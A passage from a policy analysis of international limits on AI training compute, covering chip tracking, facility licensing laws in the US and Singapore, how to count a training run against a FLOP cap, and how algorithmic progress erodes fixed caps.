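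The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is uncertain because it rests on a single public test of the satellite-image classifier mentioned earlier, which found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in the sample and none below. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But deliberate hiding makes every method less reliable, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

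### Paying the owners

For small clusters, governments would depend heavily on sales records and on owners who come forward. Scher and colleagues suggest paying them to do so. A government could buy the chips and put them in a monitored facility, or subsidise the electricity for owners who move their chips there but keep ownership. It could also buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Scher and colleagues expect these programmes to help most with clusters of about 100 H100-equivalents or fewer, which satellites cannot pick out.

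Buying the entire stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would cost more than $600 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. The actual cost would be lower, because newer chips provide more capacity per dollar and used ones lose value. Buying 100,000 H100-equivalents from small owners would be a more plausible public programme, costing about $3 billion at the same price.

In the United States, compensation may be a constitutional duty as well as an incentive. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. Scher and colleagues mention the clause as a possible legal basis for consolidating chips but do not say which of their measures would require payment.

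Confiscation or compulsory purchase would clearly require the government to compensate owners. Registration places little burden on owners and seems unlikely to require compensation. Forced relocation is harder to classify, because owners keep their property but lose physical possession of it. For the owner of a large datacenter, restrictions on use could matter more than relocation. Its chips might stay where they are and still lose much of their value, because the owner could no longer use them for large training runs. American courts generally judge restrictions on the use of property case by case. Leaving chips in private ownership therefore reduces the likely cost to the government, but owners could still claim compensation for their losses.

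### Old chips and built-in controls

Built-in monitoring devices could one day make relocation unnecessary, but old chips would still be a problem. In the system that Aarne and Petrie examine, new AI chips carry a secure processor that can report on or restrict what the chip does. Chips made earlier lack this processor, and many would still be powerful enough to be used to break the rules.

Aarne and Petrie's plan for existing chips begins with a census. Owners would then register their chips, and inspectors would make random visits to check that the owners still had them and had not built a powerful unregistered cluster. Aarne and Petrie hope that manufacturers could recall and retrofit some of the chips. They would register even fairly small holdings, because a register is cheap to run and would let governments impose stricter oversight later if old chips proved more dangerous than expected.

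This is a limited form of grandfathering, in which old chips are exempt from the hardware requirement but must still be registered. It is easier to defend than a complete exemption because governments can reverse it. To reverse a complete exemption, governments would first have to find chips they had never recorded, and some would have changed hands by then.

Retrofitting may come too late for many existing chips. Scher and colleagues think monitoring devices would take two to five years to develop and could then take another one to two years to fit to old chips, provided that governments were already tracking the chips. The total of three to seven years is about as long as a chip lasts.

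Weaker controls could arrive within months. For example, manufacturers could add location tracking to the chips' internal software and bundle it with security updates that owners want. But owners could refuse the update, and current chips would probably not withstand a determined state. Scher and colleagues therefore regard such tracking as a supplement to inspections, useful mainly against individuals and companies.

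Destroying the existing chips would remove the need to monitor them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments also dismantled the supply chain, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build the computing capacity for superintelligence, which would give others much more time to intervene. They propose keeping the chips so that people can keep using existing AI models, which run on the same hardware.

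## What a facility licence requires

Once a covered cluster is in a known building, the location rule depends on how much power an authority has over the building. Governments use four kinds of permission for such sites, and people often call all of them licences.

### Declaring, registering, certifying and licensing

An owner who declares a site tells the authority that it exists and what it contains. The authority can ask for missing details, but it has no permission to refuse or withdraw, so the site may operate even if officials object. The duty to report large clusters under Executive Order 14110 worked this way.

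Registration puts the site on an official list. A registrar can reject a false or incomplete entry and remove a site that no longer qualifies, but must normally accept any owner who supplies the right information. Certification adds an assessor, who judges the site's quality against a published standard and may refuse a certificate or later withdraw it. The owner of an uncertified site may lose customers but can still run it legally.

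A licensing regime makes it unlawful to operate a facility without permission. The authority can refuse an applicant, attach conditions to a licence, suspend it, or revoke it, which forces the site to stop operating. Singapore moved from certification to licensing in 2026. Its digital ministry, MDDI, had relied on advisory security guidelines and a "Green Mark" certificate but concluded that the sector needed "a common statutory baseline", according to the ministry's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026). The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) forbids anyone to operate a datacenter above a certain size without a licence.

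The facilities that Scher and colleagues call "declared" are close to licensed ones, because their draft treaty bans covered clusters anywhere else.

### Conditions and their purposes

Most conditions depend on inspection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that auditors of the largest datacenters receive regular, anonymised reports on how the chips are used. Inspectors could later visit to compare the reports with the hardware and check that nobody had tampered with it. Without a right of entry, the authority would have to rely on what the operator told it.

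A licence could also require operators to keep AI chips apart from other hardware. Inspectors could then count the machines in one hall instead of searching a building full of web servers, and would have less reason to access other customers' data. The authority could shut down the AI hall without cutting off a bank that rents space next door. The rule would have to allow ordinary processors and storage in the AI hall, since AI chips need them to work.

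Physical and network security protect what is on the chips. Heim and colleagues want operators to prevent the theft of model weights and training data, and attacks on models that many services rely on. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and the highest levels are for attacks by states. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company had reached even the third level. A licence that required the top level immediately would have closed every leading developer's site, so an authority would probably have to raise the standard in stages.

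Usage records link computing to an identifiable customer and help investigators find out who was responsible for an incident. Operators would need to keep them for years, because a model can cause harm long after its training ends.

The operator should also be able to stop a job, and should have tested that it can. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 1.2 days to complete the largest run that the draft treaty allows, so a stop order that takes a week to carry out would come too late. Regular drills would show how long a shutdown takes and whether it disrupts other customers.

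A facility licence requires its holder to report changes so that the licence stays accurate. New chips can multiply a site's capacity without altering the building, and a sale can give control of the site to someone the authority would have refused. Under Singapore's bill, a licence transfer is void unless the authority approves it, and datacenter licensees must report changes in shareholdings and voting power.

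A licence holder must be able to meet all these conditions, and a datacenter may have several candidates. The law firm Kelley Drye (2025) notes that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, provide network security and use the computing power. Under a 2025 US rule, the chips' owner had to apply, according to guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Singapore's bill puts the duty on whoever has the most authority over the site's operating, maintenance and environmental policies. A landlord can let inspectors in but may be unable to stop a tenant's computing job, and a tenant who owns the chips may have no right to admit visitors. A licence would therefore have to bind both, or require its holder to secure the necessary rights by contract.

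### What existing and abandoned laws control

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have given operators of computing clusters duties that mainly concerned their customers. The duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, generally one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. The bill required the operator to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator had to repeat these checks before each later use of that much compute. It also had to log the customer's access, keep compliance records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

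SB 1047 would have imposed several of the conditions of a facility licence without creating a licence. Its shutdown duty would have given the operator some control over a job, but nobody would have had to approve the job before it started, and the operator would not have needed permission to run the site.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, controlled chip exports. A datacenter company could apply to become a "validated end user" and receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes two versions of this status. Universal status let firms from the United States and certain allied and partner countries build datacenters almost anywhere outside arms-embargoed countries. National status let firms from any country not under an arms embargo build them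 in specified locations.

Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) reports that the rule limited where universal users could put their computing power and how much national users could have. A universal user could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the United States and 18 allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. The rule controlled the location, size and ownership of sites, but did not require approval of each training run. Validated status worked more like a valuable certificate than an operating licence, because a company that lost it would have had to go back to applying for export licences but would not have had to close its datacenters.

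The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under the replacement, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a datacenter anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Linked datacenters count together towards the threshold, and the new rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop firms getting round export controls by renting chips in third countries. If an operator has no such customers, the new rule does not limit the models it trains.

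Singapore's new law comes closest to a facility licence. Parliament passed it on 7 October 2026, as Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, though officials were still working out the detailed requirements. It will take effect on a date the minister chooses. Apart from some exempt sites, datacenters designed to supply at least 3 megawatts to their computing equipment will need a licence that deals mainly with energy efficiency. From 10 megawatts, datacenters that house other firms' equipment or provide cloud services will also need a security and resilience licence, which will require them to protect the site, plan for recovery from disruptions and report serious incidents.

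This law regulates the site but doesn't require operators to check customers or get approval for computing jobs. The authority must specify the site's maximum electrical load in the energy licence, but need not specify which chips the site may contain. An operator could replace ordinary servers with AI chips without exceeding that load, unless a special condition prevented it. The security licence doesn't cover datacenters that a firm uses only internally, so a developer training models on its own chips could fall outside it.

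The four laws measure size in different units. The US export rules use "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The table converts the thresholds to H100-equivalents. The Singapore conversion is based on the assumption that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about a megawatt.

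| Law | Threshold | Approximate H100-equivalents | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁰ operations a second | 101,000 | Customer, with a shutdown switch for the job |
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | More than 26.9 million points shipped to one recipient in a year | 1,700 | Site |
| US remote-access rule | More than 12 million points for the listed customers | 760 | Customer |
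| Singapore, energy licence | 3 megawatts | 3,000 | Site |
| Singapore, security licence | 10 megawatts | 10,000 | Site |

Even the lowest of these thresholds is nearly 50 times the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Experience with these laws would therefore reveal little about licensing the owners of small clusters.

### Would licences protect the largest operators?

Critics object that licensing would entrench a few large companies. Epoch AI estimates that five companies already held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Licensing did not cause this concentration, but it could make the leaders harder to challenge.

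Many compliance costs are fixed, so they are a greater burden on small sites. Suppose guards, audits and record-keeping cost an operator $3 million a year. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that is about 1% of the value of the chips in a site with 10,000 of them, but nearly their full value in a site with 100. The owner of the smaller site would have to rent computing power from a larger one, whose operator might also be a competitor.

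The criteria for granting licences can also favour established firms. Singapore's authority must consider whether an applicant has run similar datacenters. Where capacity is scarce, it may also allocate licences without a competition to firms whose business it considers economically or strategically important. Land and power are limited in Singapore, so a licence there is partly a share of a scarce resource. Lee reports that four operators received 200 megawatts of new capacity in August 2026.

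Heim and colleagues expect their oversight scheme to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would apply only to providers of large-scale AI infrastructure and to customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Belfield counts concentration as an advantage, since governments could focus on five to ten companies. These arguments hold for a high threshold but not for the draft treaty's, which covers anyone with slightly more than $500,000 of chips.

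Fair-access duties could help firms that have to rent chips. An early version of SB 1047 required cluster operators to publish uniform prices and forbade unlawful discrimination in access, while allowing discounts for universities and public bodies. But a published price is little help if the operator has no spare chips or has reserved them for its own models. To be effective, a duty would have to make operators set aside some capacity for outside customers, and the regulator would have to decide how much.

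Governments could also provide computing power themselves. SB 1047 included plans for a public cloud called CalCompute, which California revived in SB 53 in 2025. Belfield suggests that a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies could carry out the largest training runs in highly secure facilities. That would reduce dependence on private operators but put even more computing power in one organisation. A modest public cloud for researchers and small firms avoids that problem, though it needs a steady supply of new chips to remain useful.

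Exempting public facilities would be a poor substitute. Singapore's energy licence does not apply to government datacenters or to those that universities dedicate to research. The exemption saves them the cost of compliance and does little harm in a law about electricity, but a similar one would leave a gap in a scheme meant to find every large training run.

### Could a regulator revoke a large operator's licence?

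Concentrated ownership also makes licences harder to revoke. The five largest owners each hold 14% of the world's AI compute on average, and some of them also run much of the ordinary cloud. Closing one of those would harm hospitals, banks and shops that had done nothing wrong.

In October 2023 the cooling system failed at a single datacenter in Singapore, disrupting banking and payment services for more than 12 hours. About 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed. AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026) puts the country's digital economy at 19.3% of its output in 2025. Not all of that depends on large datacenters, but a minister who closed a major cloud provider would cause the kind of disruption the new law is meant to prevent, on a much larger scale than in 2023.

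That law gives the authority strong powers on paper. It may suspend a security licence for up to a year, or revoke it for a serious breach or because it is "undesirable in the public interest" for the operator to continue. An order takes effect no sooner than 14 days after the operator receives it. An operator that wants to give up its licence must normally give six months' notice and obtain consent. If an orderly exit takes that long, it is hard to believe that the authority would force an operator out within weeks, although it could set a later date.

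Fourteen days is also far too long to wait before stopping a dangerous training run. In that time, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete about twelve runs at the draft treaty's cap. The law's emergency powers would help little, because the minister may use them only against threats to the continuous provision of a service. An AI licence would have to include a separate power to halt a run immediately.

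American officials have so far avoided shutting down datacenters over their customers. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS told genuine datacenter operators who otherwise complied with export rules that they could continue their current activities. The November rule gives datacenters that already serve the listed companies at large scale 90 days to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could limit their supply of new chips but would not stop them from running the chips they have.

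The threat to withhold new chips is easier to believe, because carrying it out does not interrupt anyone's service. It would also hurt the operator, whose chips would wear out while competitors kept buying better ones. Belfield similarly proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. But withholding new chips would not stop a forbidden run on chips the operator already has.

A regulator could stop training and let inference continue. The public depends on finished models and ordinary cloud services, whereas halting a training run at first hurts mainly its developer, who can resume from a saved checkpoint if the regulator later allows it. A regulator could therefore credibly threaten to halt one job, ban training at one site or suspend one AI hall, provided the operator had kept its AI chips separate and tested its shutdown procedure.

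A threat to revoke all of a large operator's licences would be credible only if someone else could take over its datacenters. Singapore's law allows a licence to be transferred only if the existing holder and the new one apply together. To make the threat credible, a government would need the power to appoint an administrator, as some countries can when a bank or an energy supplier fails. Without that power, the same breach could put a small operator out of business but set a large one back by no more than a few months' training at one site.

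## What counts as one training run, and how the cap is measured

To stop a training run at the cap, an authority needs to know which computations belong to the run and how many operations they have used. Counting the operations is mostly arithmetic, but which computations to include depends on how a run is defined. A loose definition would let a developer do several times as much training under the same cap.

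### Estimating the size of a run

Developers usually estimate training compute from the design of the model. The standard formula applies to a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token it processes:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Nearly all parameters are weights, and a token is a word or part of one. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

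An operator would instead start from the hardware, using the formula given earlier. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 20.7 trillion tokens. The run uses 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (about the speed of an H100), for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

From the model: 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2.07 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

From the hardware: 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

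The estimates match because the example leaves out repeated work. In a real run, chips redo work after failures and recompute some intermediate results to save memory, so a count of all their operations would be higher than the model formula's estimate.

The operator knows how many chips it has rented out, how fast they are and for how long. It can estimate utilisation from power consumption, but it normally can't see the number of parameters or training tokens. Even without a utilisation figure, it can calculate an upper limit on the run's compute by assuming the chips ran at full speed. In 90 days, 20,000 chips would perform at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or twice that with 8-bit arithmetic. From billing records alone, the operator can tell that such a run stayed below 10²⁷ FLOP, but not whether it stayed below 10²⁶.

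The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer that switches to lower-precision 8-bit arithmetic finishes sooner but does not reduce its count.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model uses an eighth of them, applying the formula to all its parameters overstates the compute eightfold. An authority therefore has to know the model's design before it can check a developer's advance estimate. Under the draft, it would have the training code and data, so its staff could calculate the compute themselves and later compare the result with the operator's records.

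### Jobs, lineages and yearly totals

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters through learning or search. The first run, pre-training, usually uses a very large body of general text. Later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions or solve mathematical problems, is called post-training, and the draft treats it as a separate run with its own cap.

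Aguirre would count every computation that could have changed the finished model, such as preparing its data and training any other AI system whose output went into it. The count goes back to the point where a person significantly changed the input.

An authority could therefore count by job, by model lineage, or by developer over a fixed period. The table applies each method to seven cases, including distillation and merging. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, which takes almost no compute. The sizes in the cases are close to the draft's caps of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run and 10²³ FLOP for post-training.

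| Case | By job | By lineage | By developer over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that pauses halfway | Two runs of 6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴, or less if the run continues into a new year |
| The same run split between two facilities | Two runs of 6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Post-training of 5 × 10²² on a released model that took 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²² | 3.05 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²² |
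| Reinforcement learning with 5 × 10²² of weight updates and 1.7 × 10²³ of text generation | 5 × 10²², if the generation runs as separate jobs | 2.2 × 10²³ plus the original model | 2.2 × 10²³, if generation counts |
| A run of 5 × 10²³ on a trillion tokens written by a 500-billion-parameter model | 5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ plus the training of the other model | 1.5 × 10²⁴, if the developer generated the text and generation counts |
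| A run of 5 × 10²³ that distils a model that took 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ | At least 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³, if someone else trained the larger model |
| A merger of ten models, each with 9 × 10²² of post-training on the same base | Ten runs of 9 × 10²² | 9 × 10²³ plus the base model | 9 × 10²³, if one developer trained all ten |

Counting by job is easiest for operators, who already bill for jobs, but it gives the lowest or joint lowest figure in every row. It can also split one large run into several, because developers routinely restart large runs from saved checkpoints after a fault. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend a pause to create a new run, since their draft lets the technical body pause a run and later allow it to proceed.

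Their text is less clear about repeated post-training. It caps each post-training run at 10²³ FLOP but does not expressly add successive runs together, so nine runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP could add about 8 × 10²³ FLOP of training to one old model. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, because each is in the monitored band, but a series of runs just below 10²² FLOP would not need their approval.

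Aguirre's rule closes this gap, but it is hard to apply literally. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, and the count for a model trained on it would include the training compute of every system that wrote some of it, unless a person had changed the text significantly. The count can also depend on whether a person or software chooses which of several trained models to keep. Aguirre leaves out the discarded models if a person chooses, but they would seem to count if software does, even though the compute and the chosen model could be identical. Scher and colleagues avoid that distinction by treating large-scale searches over training settings as training runs.

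Lineage counting would also need an exception for old models if the cap were as low as the draft's. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Under lineage counting, a student who fine-tuned one of them for an afternoon would produce a model over the cap. The draft's separate post-training limit solves this by counting only the new compute. That limit also applies when a developer continues pre-training an old model, because the draft classes all further training of pre-agreement models as post-training.

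Capping each developer's yearly total avoids arguments about which computations belong together, and the necessary data may soon be easier to get. Aguirre proposes that whoever holds the chips report all computation done on them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company allocates its compute. But a total reveals little about any one model. A firm that trained 200 small models of 10²² FLOP each would use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the draft's cap, without building anything powerful. Several companies could also split the training of one model so that each stayed below the limit.

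Merging needs stricter treatment than the tiny amount of compute it uses would suggest. It uses the same averaging as the distributed training described earlier, but only once, at the end of training. If an authority counted the merged models separately, a developer could present a distributed run as a collection of small ones.

The most workable rule would probably count all the compute spent on a model's weights since the agreement began, across all stages and sites, including compute spent on the weights of any models merged into it. Compute that a developer used to generate training text would count, but the compute behind older models and text from the open web would not. Inspectors could compare the sum for all of a developer's models with its yearly compute total to see how much training it had not accounted for. They would still need workload checks to link separate jobs to one model.

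### Reinforcement learning and generated text

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Generating the attempts can take most of the compute, and it looks much like ordinary inference to a datacenter operator.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer trains on only one in ten of the tokens it generates, each token used for training takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and six to train on, so the weight updates account for only about 23% of the compute. With 5 × 10²² FLOP of updates, as in the table, the whole process takes about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the draft's post-training cap.

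The draft's definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so generating attempts for the model to learn from probably counts. A developer could dispute this if it had generated the attempts weeks earlier on other chips and called them a dataset. The definition applies even less clearly to text that a separate model writes, because writing it doesn't change any model's parameters. Yet a dense model with 500 billion parameters needs 10²⁴ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, which is as much as the draft allows for an entire training run. Inspectors would at least see the text, since the developer must give them access to its training data.

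Leaving reinforcement learning out of the count would leave a serious gap. The evidence comes from comparing models' capability scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, three successive models, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss.

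The comparison between companies is rough because they measure loss on different data and Anthropic used varying test settings for the capability scores. The three Claude models are better evidence because they come from one developer. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. A compute cap that ignored text generation would create the same incentive.

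### The proposed caps and the models of 2026

Before the draft treaty, *Taking control* (2023) proposed a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Companies planning runs above some lower threshold would have had to show affirmative evidence of safety. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, rather than a fixed cap.

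| Proposal | Oversight begins | Run cap |
|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* | A threshold below the cap | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | No fixed figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP (registration) | 10²⁷ FLOP |

The two caps at 10²⁷ FLOP may not be equally strict, because Aguirre's also counts the compute used to train all the earlier models that a model derives from. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to distil a smaller model from one that had taken 9 × 10²⁶ to train. A cap on single runs would allow both runs, but Aguirre's would count 1.1 × 10²⁷ for the smaller model and forbid it.

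Radar Digital reports, citing Kaplan's post, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The forum user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore have allowed most of the models Anthropic released that year, at least if the authority counted only each model's own training. The draft treaty's much lower cap would have forbidden any that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

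The size of the largest models is less certain. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suggests 3 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0. Outsiders' estimates like these are no substitute for operators' records, since neither figure comes from a developer and Nesov had just halved his estimate of the compute behind some earlier Claude models in response to Anthropic's disclosure.

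Sacks objects that a safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would impose costs on smaller developers and help richer ones. A developer with 1,000 chips like those in the example above would need about 290 days to reach that threshold, so it would rarely affect the smallest firms. His objection is stronger against the draft treaty, because the same chips would reach its monitored band in seven hours.

Scher and colleagues set their cap slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They meant the gap as a buffer against better algorithms.

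### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

An algorithm that trains an equally good model with less compute weakens every fixed cap. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year, then after *t* years:

effective cap = written cap × *k*ᵗ

Scher and colleagues base their assumed threefold yearly fall on a 2024 estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and colleagues in December 2025, puts *k* at about 6. The difference becomes large within a few years. For a cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP, the table shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the start to match what the cap later allows, and how low the cap would have to go to stay as strict as it was at first.

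| Years | Effective cap, threefold progress | Effective cap, sixfold progress | Cap needed, threefold | Cap needed, sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

If progress is threefold a year, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a 2026 run of 10²⁶ FLOP after 4.2 years, or after 2.6 years if progress is sixfold. The cap proposed in *Taking control* has already loosened in this way. After three years of progress at these rates, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a 2023 run that used between 27 and 216 times as much compute.

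Anthropic's disclosure shows that developers can now build leading models with less compute than many outsiders had assumed, though it does not give a yearly rate. backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He guesses that new methods reduced the compute needed in 2026 by about a factor of three, so matching a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still take 10²⁶. On his figures, the draft's cap still leaves a hundredfold margin, but the calculation above suggests that this margin would last only a few years without further restrictions.

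A constant rate is a simplification. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The speedup began in April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The index reflects larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so it does not measure *k* directly, but it gives little reason to expect *k* to fall on its own.

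Low caps may loosen more slowly than high ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. He gives an invented example of a method that saves a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but three quarters at 10²⁵ FLOP. If much recent progress is of this kind, rates measured on the largest models overstate how fast a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP loosens. This gives governments another reason to prefer a low cap, though nobody has yet published the data needed to tell how strong that reason is.

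### Lowering the cap

Several proposals provide for lowering the cap as algorithms improve. Aguirre would let an international agency do this, or raise the cap if that proved safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular reviews by an expert panel and cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission revise the Act's compute threshold without a full vote in Parliament.

Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and either could block approval. If they disagreed, the old cap would return and continue to loosen. Negotiators could instead write a yearly reduction into the treaty that stays in force unless both governments agree to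 suspend it.

To gather evidence for each reduction, the technical body could test the models from approved runs to see whether the same amount of compute was producing stronger models. These tests would miss any progress that developers kept out of those runs.

A lower cap is also harder to enforce. After three years of sixfold progress, the cap would have to be 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which an unmonitored set of 16 H100s could reach in less than four days. To keep the original two-year delay, governments would have to monitor ever smaller sets of chips. Even a single H100 would need monitoring after two and a half years of threefold progress, or about a year and a half of sixfold progress. Small sets are the hardest to find, so lowering the cap can preserve the delay only for a limited time.

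### Using capability tests

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the compute cap whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. They would keep compute as the main limit because tests can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They would also add a substantial safety margin because tests are imprecise.

Test results also depend on how much compute a model may use during the test. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. For a dense model with 500 billion parameters, generating that many tokens takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the draft's training cap. A regulator that tested the model with a smaller budget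 could conclude that it was harmless and leave the cap too high.

Developers have begun to discuss other measures. Kaplan recounts that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. No company would exceed a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. An authority could also track loss during a run and stop the run when it reached the limit, but it would have no measured loss to check before the run began.

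But loss and capability can change at very different speeds. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the preceding years. Measures of capability have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they help build their successors. Independent evaluators with access to the companies would take part.

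Compute thresholds can also be too strict, restricting models that are safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, lists this among its five main challenges. The draft treaty would address it with exemptions that allow training for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles to exceed the cap under supervision. Tests would help to show which exemptions were safe, but most of the results would come only after training. Since the decision to allow a run must be made before it starts, tests are better suited to adjusting the compute cap than to replacing it.

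### Restricting research

Governments could also try to slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap. Better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, according to a guess in the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*. If that is right, a cap that stopped only the growth of training runs would not slow most AI progress, except where research depends on large runs.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary here. They worry about sudden breakthroughs as well as steady improvement. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at a threefold improvement per year. A similar discovery could weaken the cap with little warning, and an approach other than neural networks might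 need far less compute from the start. Their draft therefore bans research that advances general AI or undermines verification, but allows work on specific applications such as self-driving cars.

They expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The inspectors' check for approved techniques might also expose some forbidden research. But ideas can spread without large computers, and a government that wanted to cheat could protect its own researchers from questioning. Tracking researchers will also become less useful as AI systems do more of the work. Anthropic reports that companies increasingly use AI systems to build their successors. These systems need chips, so inspectors at licensed facilities might notice some of their research.

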